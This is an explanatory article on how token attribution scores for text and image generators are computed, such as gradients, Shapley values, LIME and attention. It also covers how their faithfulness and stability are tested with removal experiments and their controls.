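# Faithfulness and stability of token attributions for instruction-following text and image generators

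## What a token attribution claims, and how it is computed

A token attribution is a list of scores, one for each token of a prompt, meant to show how much each token contributed to a generative model's output. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model takes as a unit of text. People usually view an attribution as a heat map of the prompt, with high-scoring words shaded dark. Researchers developed many of these scores for classifiers, which pick one label from a few, and later applied them to models that generate text or images. The scores are easy to produce and view, but it is much harder to establish that they reflect what the output depended on, or that they would stay similar if the prompt were slightly reworded.

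### How a prompt becomes text or an image

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it takes the prompt together with everything it has produced so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of them, often by a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe this loop for Llama and Mistral, two families of models with versions that developers have trained further to follow instructions. Since every step yields a probability, the whole response has one too. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, obtain it from the chain rule of probability:

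$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of n tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per response token, which is easier to work with.

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly runs the network, subtracting part of the predicted noise at each step until an image is left. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture.

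A text encoder, which is a second network, turns the prompt's tokens into vectors. In many image generators, cross-attention layers weight these vectors separately for each position in the image at every step. The word-to-region maps in a later section come from these weights. Many systems also run each step twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and amplify the difference so that the image follows the text more closely. An image editor that takes written instructions also receives a source image. These systems don't readily provide a probability for the finished image comparable to the one a language model gives for its response, so an attribution for an image has to explain some other number.

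### The target

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, treats an attribution as a vector that distributes credit for one number, the target f(x), among the parts of an input x. An attribution is incomplete without a stated target, because the same prompt and response can give very different scores for different targets.

Suppose a model is given a report with the prompt "Summarise the report in French", and it answers in French that profits fell. The word "French" matters enormously if the target is the probability that the reply begins with "Le" rather than "The". It may hardly matter if the target is the probability that the reply describes a fall in profits rather than a rise, which depends mainly on the figures in the report. Both attributions can be correct, so a heat map can be judged right or wrong only if its target is specified.

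The same thing happens in real models. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary attributions for "barking" usually give the highest score to the token just before it. Here that token is "from", which explains why the next word is a verb in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig changed the target to the model's score for "barking" minus its score for an alternative. The most important word was then "dog" when the alternative was "crying", and "stop" when it was "walking". They also tested the method on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. Overall, the contrastive scores identified that word better than the ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random ones. Yin and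 Neubig chose the expected word by rule in advance, so the test measures agreement with grammar and only indirectly what the model relied on.

For a longer response, a common choice is the log-probability of the whole text, held fixed. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* and call it sequence log-probability. Holding the response fixed gives a single text to compare, since a model would often write something else once a prompt word is removed. But with the response fixed, each token also depends on the response tokens before it, so once "Le rapport" is in place, the model will probably continue in French whether or not the prompt contains "French". Most of that word's effect therefore falls on the first token or two, and in a sum over two hundred tokens, other prompt words can outweigh it.

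Researchers can also narrow the target to part of the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) targets chosen sentences of the response and scores the sentences of the prompt rather than its tokens. Admoni and colleagues treat a model's answer and its own explanation of that answer as two targets. For a Llama model on one set of commonsense questions, the word rankings for the two targets had an average correlation of only 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order. For images, the target may be a region of the picture, or how much the picture changes when the prompt changes.

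### Three ways to compute the scores

The cheapest scores come from attention weights, which the model computes anyway. In each layer of a language model, the position that is producing the next token forms a query vector q, and every position i that it can draw on supplies a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The weight on position i is

$$\lambda_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

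where d is the length of the vectors and softmax rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to one. The layer then passes on the weighted sum of the values. To use attention as an attribution, one takes λ_i as the score of token i. A model has many layers, each with several sets of weights in parallel, so somebody has to pick a layer, average over them or multiply them through. The more serious trouble is that a weight is only half of a contribution. A token with a large weight changes nothing if later layers make no use of its value vector. Huang and Chan caution that attention weights do not necessarily reflect actual contributions, and Sarpong and Commey point to experiments in which quite different weights led to nearly the same prediction.

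Gradient methods ask how fast the target changes as the input changes. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the slope of the target with respect to that vector. Input times gradient multiplies the two:

$$\phi_i = x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

This takes one backward pass through the network. It fails where the target is locally flat: a word may have pushed a probability from 0.1 to 0.999, and yet the slope at 0.999 is close to zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by adding up slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the real input:

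$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, which might be a row of zeros or of padding tokens.

Perturbation methods leave the inside of the model alone. They change the prompt and record what happens to the target. Leave-one-out is the plainest of them:

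$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\neg i})$$

where the last term is the target without token i. For a prompt of m tokens this needs m + 1 runs of the model. "Without" can mean several things, though. One can delete the token, mask it, set its embedding to zero or put another word in its place, and each choice (the intervention operator) may give a different score. Shilpika and colleagues average over every token in the vocabulary that could have stood in that position, weighted by how probable the model makes it given the rest of the prompt. Their score is the logarithm of the response's probability under the real prompt divided by its probability under that average. It has no settings to tune, but they evaluated it on only seven prompts, with eight models.

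Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, also consider what a token does when other tokens are missing. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt in random order and noting how much the target moves when token i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

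N is the full set of tokens, and v(S) is the target when only the tokens in S are present. The number of subsets doubles with each added token, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about twenty tokens. Beyond that, software samples token orders at random, and halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model near one input with a simpler one. It generates many altered versions of the text by removing words at random, records the target for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original:

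$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here z_i is 1 if word i is kept and 0 if it is removed, π(z) is the closeness weight, and the fitted coefficients w_i are the scores. Ribeiro and his co-authors also limited how many words could receive a score, to keep the result readable. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Transparent AI* that LIME scores need not add up to the model's actual output. This objection does not apply for one particular choice of π, which makes the linear model reproduce the Shapley values.

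A prompt of two words is enough to show these methods disagreeing without anyone having made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey use a target equal to the product of two inputs, so that it is 1 only if both words are present. The opposite case is a target that is 1 if either word is present, as when a prompt asks for French twice over. Working both out by hand, with an empty prompt as the baseline and equal weights for the linear model, gives these scores:

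| Method | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Linear surrogate | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Leave-one-out gives both redundant words a score of zero, although removing both would have changed the reply to English. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this, but they give each word ½ whether either word alone is enough or both are needed (the product case). The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline prompt already contains the first word, integrated gradients gives scores of 0 and 1 in the product case.

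Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline, path and perturbation. Methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

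Access to the model often determines which methods an investigator can use. Attention and gradients require a copy of the model that the investigator can inspect and run. If a vendor offers the model only through an interface, perturbation is the only option, and it is harder there because, as Shilpika and colleagues note, token probabilities are easy to get from a model run locally but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. If only text or an image comes back, the target has to be computed from the outputs, for instance by measuring how far the reply to an altered prompt differs from the original reply. A later section covers gSMILE, a perturbation method for text generators and image editors. The repeated queries that perturbation requires also cost money, which is one reason why *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*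 proposes an interpreter that makes no further calls to the model when it explains a response.

### What it means for an attribution to be good

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. For a token attribution, this means how well the scores reflect what the output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

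Explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

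They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong somewhere, and a single counterexample proves little. Researchers can test a heat map by removing the dark words, which should change the output if those words matter. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures in the next section are based on this idea. But a heat map also relies on the assumption that each word contributes independently of the others, which is false in both columns of the table above.

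Stability is the degree to which an attribution stays the same when the prompt changes slightly without changing its meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume a model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly. On that assumption, an attribution that varies widely across similar inputs must be unfaithful. The assumption can fail, since a model may reach the same reply from two wordings by relying on different words, and an accurate attribution should then differ too. Mathematically, stability can be stated as a bound requiring the scores to change by at most some constant times the change in the input. Such a bound is awkward to apply to text because words do not change by small amounts.

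Run-to-run consistency is a narrower property, the degree to which the scores stay the same when they are recomputed for the same prompt. Methods that draw random samples, such as LIME and sampled Shapley values, vary from run to run. Gradients on a fixed response involve no sampling, so repeating the computation gives the same scores apart from small numerical differences, whether or not those scores are faithful.

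Some attribution methods fit a simple model around one prompt, and surrogate fidelity measures how closely that model reproduces the generator's responses to altered prompts. Ribeiro and colleagues called their version local fidelity and acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model being explained is strongly non-linear even close to the input. For example, the linear surrogate for the two-word product predicts 0.75 for the full prompt, where the true value is 1, and accounts for two thirds of the variance over the four possible prompts.

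An invented heat map shows how these properties come apart. Suppose that some method returns the following scores, rescaled to add up to one:

| Summarise | the | report | in | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

If the target is the probability that the reply is in French, almost anyone would find this map plausible. But the map is unfaithful if the attached report is itself in French and the model would have answered in French anyway, because deleting "French" then changes nothing. If the target is instead the probability that the summary leaves out the company's debts, the same map looks implausible, because a reader would expect "report" or "Summarise" to receive the weight. It is still faithful if this model drops the debts whenever it summarises in French and restores them when "French" is deleted.

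A rule that gives 0.60 to any language name would produce this map on every run, even after "document" replaces "report", so the map would be consistent and stable but have no connection to the model. A gradient method might return these scores on every run but move most of the weight to "in" after the same replacement, which would make it consistent but unstable. If the map came from a linear surrogate fitted to only six altered prompts, the fit would generally be perfect, because five scores and a constant give the surrogate six adjustable numbers. Fitting it to six new prompts could then give a very different map. High fidelity on the prompts used for the fit is therefore poor evidence, and an investigator should measure it on other prompts.

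A faithful map is often useful to someone debugging or auditing a model even when it looks implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would not help it elsewhere. A developer who chose the attribution method with the most sensible-looking maps might well have rejected the one that exposed this. Trusting a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and on a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made that prediction. Stability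 also matters in practice, because an auditor usually examines one wording of a prompt while users will type many others.

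## Removing words and measuring the change in the text

Most published tests of faithfulness assume that deleting the words a heat map marks as important should change the output. The researcher removes the highest-scoring tokens, runs the model again and records how far the target score falls. The test works for any attribution method and needs no human judge, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

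The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark for text classifiers by DeYoung and colleagues. Its seven datasets include passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer, and agreement with those passages served as a measure of plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues removed words instead. If r is the rationale, meaning the set of tokens that an explanation marks as important, then

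$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the target falls when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only the rationale is kept. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

In an invented example, a model given the earlier prompt "Summarise the report in French" replies in French with probability 0.90. The probability is 0.05 without the word "French" and 0.30 with "French" as the whole prompt. For a rationale consisting of that one word, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The comprehensiveness score is close to the best possible because the model rarely replies in French without the word. The sufficiency score is poor because a model that receives only "French" has no task to carry out and may well ask in English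 what the user wants.

A method can improve its sufficiency by marking more tokens. If it marks the whole prompt, sufficiency is zero and comprehensiveness is usually high. A fair comparison therefore has each method mark the same number of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues averaged results over rationales of several lengths, from 1% to 50% of the text.

Deletion and insertion curves extend this to every possible length. For a deletion curve, software removes the tokens one after another, highest score first, and records the target at each step. For an insertion curve it starts from an empty prompt and puts the tokens back in the same order. The heat map in the previous section ranked the words "French", "report", "Summarise", "in", "the". With more invented numbers, the two curves might look like this:

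| Tokens removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The area under the curve summarizes each row in one number. With the points joined by straight lines and the whole prompt counted as a width of one, the area is 0.12 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.56 for insertion, where higher is better. A method that ranked the words in reverse would delete "the" first and "French" last. Its deletion curve would be the insertion row read from right to left, so its area would be 0.56 instead of 0.12.

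These areas depend only on how the tokens rank by score. A map that gives "French" 0.60 and one that gives it 0.21 get the same result if they rank the words alike. Infidelity, which Shilpika and colleagues use alongside the other measures, also depends on the sizes of the scores. It removes random sets of tokens, uses the sum of each set's scores to predict the fall in the target, and averages the squared errors of these predictions.

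### When the output is a long text

A classifier returns one probability, but a text generator may write an entirely different reply when a word is removed from its prompt. Forced decoding, described in the previous section, is one way to avoid this problem. It places the original response after the altered prompt and measures the probability that the model gives to each token of that response. This takes one run per altered prompt and involves no random draws. As noted earlier, though, the opening words of the response give the model much of the information that the deleted prompt word would have supplied.

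Alternatively, one can have the model write a new reply to the altered prompt, then compare it with the old one. This is closer to what a user would see, but the reply varies from run to run, and someone has to decide what counts as the same content.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* applies both kinds of test to the same explanations. The study split tables of facts about real people into sentences of one fact each, then had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two mid-sized open models, write a biography from those facts alone. An explanation selects the fact sentences behind one sentence of the biography. The tests measure how much of that sentence survives, whereas *ERASER* measured how much the target fell, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good here. The summary figure is the gap between the two, f(r) − f(x∖r)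 in the earlier notation. In the "French" example, it would be 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

The study measured survival in three ways. For entailment, a separate language model judges whether a newly written biography implies the original sentence. Cosine similarity compares the original sentence with the nearest sentence of the new text, using vectors that represent their meaning. The third measure scores the fixed original sentence by its log-likelihood L, rescaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0:

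$$F(x')=\frac{L(x')-L(\varnothing)}{L(x)-L(\varnothing)}$$

Values outside that range count as 0 or 1. The gaps for Llama show how much depends on this choice:

| How the explanation chose sentences | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI, the study's own method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using only generated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words with the output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
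| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The word-matching method selects facts whose wording resembles the sentence to be explained, without using the model. It performs far better than every other method on log-likelihood but worse than ESCI on entailment. A biography often copies names and dates from the facts, so removing the matching fact makes those exact tokens improbable. The model may still convey the same fact in other words, in which case the entailment score barely changes. The log-likelihood result is more useful for tracing a copied phrase, and the entailment result for tracing a false claim.

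A log-likelihood test is also circular for leave-one-out attribution, which scores each sentence by how much the log-likelihood falls when that sentence is removed. The study therefore used only entailment to compare ESCI with methods that need access to the model's internals or probabilities. On Llama, leave-one-out still reached a gap of 0.123 and a version of LIME that used likelihoods reached 0.149, both higher than ESCI's 0.108, so circularity alone does not explain their advantage.

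ESCI's main attraction is that, once trained, it can explain a response without querying the target model. Its developers first train a network to distinguish the target model's real prompt and response pairs from mismatched ones, then use that network to train a second one, which selects the prompt sentences. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model. LIME needs about 1,000 queries for a prompt of fifteen sentences, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after about twenty such prompts.

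Scoring whole sentences keeps the altered prompts grammatical and leaves fewer units to test, but the token scores then have to be combined. The sentence-level study adds them up, which favours long sentences. Other researchers average them, which can hide one decisive word in a long sentence. The study also keeps every sentence with a positive score, so different methods keep different numbers of sentences, and the gap partly reflects those numbers. A method that keeps very few sentences will tend to have a negative gap, because most of the prompt remains when its selection is removed.

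### Models that know the answer anyway

Removal tests are less sensitive when the model can supply the deleted information from its training. Suppose a prompt states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the generated biography repeats it. Deleting that sentence from the prompt may change nothing, because the model already learned her birthplace. An attribution then scores poorly on comprehensiveness even if it correctly identifies the sentence as the source of "Warsaw" in the original run.

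The sentence-level study attributes the limited effect of removal, for every method, to the model's use of outside knowledge. On Llama, the new biography still had an entailment score of 0.512 after the sentences ESCI chose were removed. The best of the other methods without access to the model's internals reduced the score only to 0.422. The model evidently used outside knowledge despite the instruction not to.

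Memory may not be the whole explanation, however. The entailment model normally classifies the new text as implying the sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. The study drops the third option and rescales the other two. A biography that leaves out Curie's birthplace can therefore still get a substantial score, which would look the same as remembering it.

This problem extends beyond famous people. A removal test measures whether the output would have been different without a word, while an attribution may be meant to identify what the model used when the word was there. The two differ whenever the model can reach the same answer another way, either from memory or from a repeated instruction, as with the redundant words in the previous section. An investigator can reduce the problem by testing with invented people or private documents, because the model has no memorized information about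 them.

### Attribution to supplied documents

Memory matters a good deal when a user gives the model a document and wants to know which passages support its answer, a task Cohen-Wang and colleagues called context attribution in *ContextCite* (2024). Their method splits the document into sentences, removes random subsets of them and records the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does, with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero. A few dozen altered documents are usually enough, since most statements in a response depend on only a few sentences.

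Besides removing the top-scoring sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of random removals. They drew new random subsets S of the document's sentences, added up the scores of the sentences in each subset, and compared the sums with what the model did:

$$\text{score}=\rho\Big(f(S),\ \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)$$

Here ρ is the rank correlation across subsets, so 1 means the scores rank all the altered documents correctly. This measure uses the whole attribution, not just its top few entries, and can detect redundancy. If a document gives a date twice, leave-one-out assigns zero to both sentences, predicting that removing them will have no effect. But when each sentence has a 50% chance of removal, both are missing from a quarter of the subsets, and there the probability of the answer drops. A linear surrogate does better because it assigns some weight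 to each sentence. It also has an advantage in this test because it is fitted to random removals of the same kind.

Fitting a new surrogate for every response is slow. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) introduced a successor, AT2, which uses random removals only during training and can then score new documents without them. AT2 learns how much to count each of the model's attention heads, the parallel sets of attention weights in each layer, so that the combined weights predict the effect of removing a sentence. Learning the combination answers one objection to using attention for attribution, that somebody has to choose a layer or an average. Because AT2's scores are trained to agree with removals, agreement in a removal test largely shows that the training generalised.

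### Influence through the model's own sentences

Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a prompt sentence may affect the answer only through those steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025) base a method called CAGE on this observation in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. The usual procedure, which they call row attribution, scores the prompt directly for each response sentence to be explained and adds up the results. It ignores the influence of earlier response sentences on later ones.

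CAGE keeps that influence in a graph. Each sentence of the prompt and response is a node, and arrows run only forward in time, from any earlier sentence to a later response sentence. Any existing attribution method can supply the raw scores T. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the arrows into each response sentence so that they add up to one:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}$$

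A_ij is the share of sentence i's influence that comes directly from sentence j. To include indirect routes, CAGE multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because no arrow points backwards.

For example, suppose a prompt has two sentences, p₁ ("Tom has three boxes of four eggs") and p₂ ("He breaks two"). The model first writes g₁ ("Tom has twelve eggs"), with 0.9 of the influence coming from p₁ and 0.1 from p₂. It then writes g₂ ("Ten are left"), with 0.1 coming from p₁, 0.3 from p₂ and 0.6 from g₁. Row attribution for g₂ gives p₁ only a third of the weight of p₂. CAGE also counts the prompt's indirect influence through g₁, so p₁ scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and p₂ scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. This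 correctly reverses the ranking, since the answer depends on the number of eggs at the start.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with between three and eight billion parameters. They used three datasets:

- Facts, where the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and an instruction to list three of them
- Math, which consists of school word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the real ones
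- MorehopQA, where a question requires the model to combine several facts from a longer text

Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without the graph. Two replace a prompt sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measure the change in the response's probability or in the whole distribution over next tokens. A third, ReAGent, substitutes words that another language model predicts. The last two are integrated gradients and a product of integrated gradients with attention weights. To test faithfulness, they overwrote prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and computed the area under the deletion curve. They also used a variant of this measure that accounts for the sizes of the scores.

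CAGE had the lower average area in every comparison. On MorehopQA and Facts, the average improvement was 11% across 40 comparisons with the larger Llama and Qwen models, and also 11% across 40 with the smaller models. On Math, it was 16% across 40 comparisons with all four models.

This consistency is good evidence that the indirect routes matter for this test, but the 120 wins are not independent. Each setting contributes two closely related measures on the same examples, and a win can be a tiny difference between averages. For one method on Facts, the area went from 0.185 to 0.184, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. The choice of underlying method often made more difference than the graph. For Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, the graph improved the area for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412, while sentence replacement had an area of 0.341 without CAGE. Walker and Ewetz did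 not compare CAGE with ContextCite or AT2.

The 40% gain in the paper's abstract comes from another measure, attribution coverage on the Math problems. It counts the original sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure. The measure rewards an even spread over all the original sentences, so a faithful attribution would score low if the model solved a problem mainly from one of them.

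CAGE also loses information by setting negative scores to zero, so it doesn't show when a sentence made the model less likely to write something. Multiplying shares along a path treats influence as linear. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and don't claim that it represents the model's internal computation. They defend the rescaling with a further experiment on a hundred MorehopQA prompts. Removing it worsened the area for sentence replacement with Qwen 3 8B from 0.186 to 0.212, but slightly improved the area for the product of attention and gradients, from 0.351 to 0.346.

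### Token scores from inside the model and from its probabilities

CAGE needs raw scores for every sentence of the response, which is expensive when they come from repeated removals. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, obtain scores for all the tokens of a prompt from one forward and one backward pass. Language models score each candidate next token by comparing their final internal vector with a stored vector for that token. The method starts with the stored vector of the correct next token and carries it backwards through the layers. At each layer it replaces the non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention, with linear approximations based on the values from the forward pass. This yields a vector t⁽⁰⁾ at each position of the prompt, and the score of a token with embedding x_i is the product of the two:

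$$\phi_i = x_i\cdot t_i^{(0)}$$

The formula has the same form as input times gradient, but Jantsch and colleagues change the backward pass to give equal weight to the content that attention moves between positions and to the signals that determine where that content goes.

They tested the scores by setting the embeddings of selected tokens to zero and recording the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the area under the curve as the most important tokens disappear, and recovery is the area when only those tokens remain. The total is recovery minus disruption, the same kind of gap as in the sentence-level study. The three datasets cover factual statements (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb). For Llama-3.1-8B, the totals on a scale of percentages were:

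| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, mean of layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random choice | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation has the highest total score on all three datasets, and its lead is clearest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Plain attention weights come second each time, which is better than their reputation suggests. They have better disruption scores than Layer-wise Target Propagation on Known 1000 (5.3 against 5.8, where lower is better) and SQuAD (17.1 against 17.7). Speed is a stronger argument for the new method. It took 129 seconds on SQuAD, while activation patching, which overwrites one internal component at a time and reruns the model, took about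 5,400.

The evidence covers only a single next token, so we can conclude little from it about long responses. The attributions are also computed for the model's raw score for that token, while the test measures the token's probability. A prompt word that lowers the raw scores of rival tokens can therefore raise this token's probability but be missing from the attribution.

By contrast, Shilpika and colleagues use a computationally intensive score, described earlier, that averages over the whole vocabulary for each prompt token. They compared it with LIME, ReAGent, occlusion (which masks one token at a time), input times gradient and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, using infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the average fall along a deletion curve. They report that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. The comparison covers six models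 but only seven prompts, the largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and the results appear only as plots. The deletion test also replaces tokens and scores a fixed response, which is close to how the method computes its scores.

Two further experiments are less circular because the models wrote new replies. In the first, Shilpika and colleagues replaced each prompt token with its likely alternatives and counted how often the model still produced exactly the original response. It did so less often when the replaced token had a high score. The second experiment used a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled reply, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made that reply more likely on average. The model's most likely substitute was a piece of the word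 "Sentence". With "Sentence" as the label, the reply began "The answer is 1997", and the nonsense word "Passentence" produced the same improvement. This result from one prompt can't validate the method, but the attribution did lead to a change that a user could see.

### What a win in a removal test means

No method can beat leave-one-out on a test that removes one token in the same way and measures the same target, because leave-one-out by definition gives its top score to the token whose removal causes the largest fall in that target. This is true for any model, so the result is not evidence of how the model behaves under a different kind of removal. Other methods have a similar advantage to the extent that their scores come from the intervention that the test uses.

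Winning such a test therefore shows that a method's token ranking agrees with the effects of one intervention on one target. Walker and Ewetz overwrote sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, Jantsch and colleagues set vectors to zero, and Shilpika and colleagues substituted other tokens, so their results can't be ranked together. Each intervention may also create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Proofs also show that the criteria can conflict with each other.

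Agreement across different interventions is more persuasive. Jantsch and colleagues scored Llama's 1,024 attention heads with both their own method and activation patching, using 200 sentences in which the model had to supply the right name. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. However, this check covered attention heads, not the words of the prompt.

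## Controls for removal tests

Deleting a word from a prompt removes evidence, but it also damages the prompt, and the damage alone may lower the target. One method may also look better than another because it removed more text. A fall that looks large may be no larger than the fall from deleting random words. Researchers have proposed controls for all three problems, mostly in work on classifiers.

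### Damaged prompts

Removing "French" from "Summarise the report in French" leaves a prompt that few people would write. A model that receives this prompt may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the missing word. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the model learned from. Hooker and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that accuracy can fall after removal either because information is missing or because the altered inputs are out-of-distribution, and that a removal test does not separate these two causes.

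One control is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. The researcher runs an attribution method on a whole dataset, removes the highest-scoring parts of every example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, the gaps alone should not lower its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the removed parts carried information that the rest did not.

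Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe two objections to ROAR in *F-Fidelity*. The first is that the positions of the gaps can reveal the label. Suppose an attribution method removes an adjective near the end of every negative review and the first word of every positive one. A model retrained on these reviews can learn to predict the label from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the method looks poor even if it found the right words. The second is the computation needed to retrain a model for every attribution method. ROAR also measures what a new model can learn from the remaining text, which may differ from what the original model used. If most reviews contain several words that indicate the label, the new model can learn to rely on whichever ones are left.

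Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found the usual argument against inputs with replaced words too weak. With a single trained model, they wrote, replacing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. They objected instead that people expect a heat map to show what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to a kind of input it never saw depends largely on accidents of training, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights.

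Suppose a model learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, software replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. Every altered input is then the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Two training runs could produce models that both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but that happen to give the mask token 0.90 and 0.20. The score for "good", measured as the drop in probability after masking, would be 0.05 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

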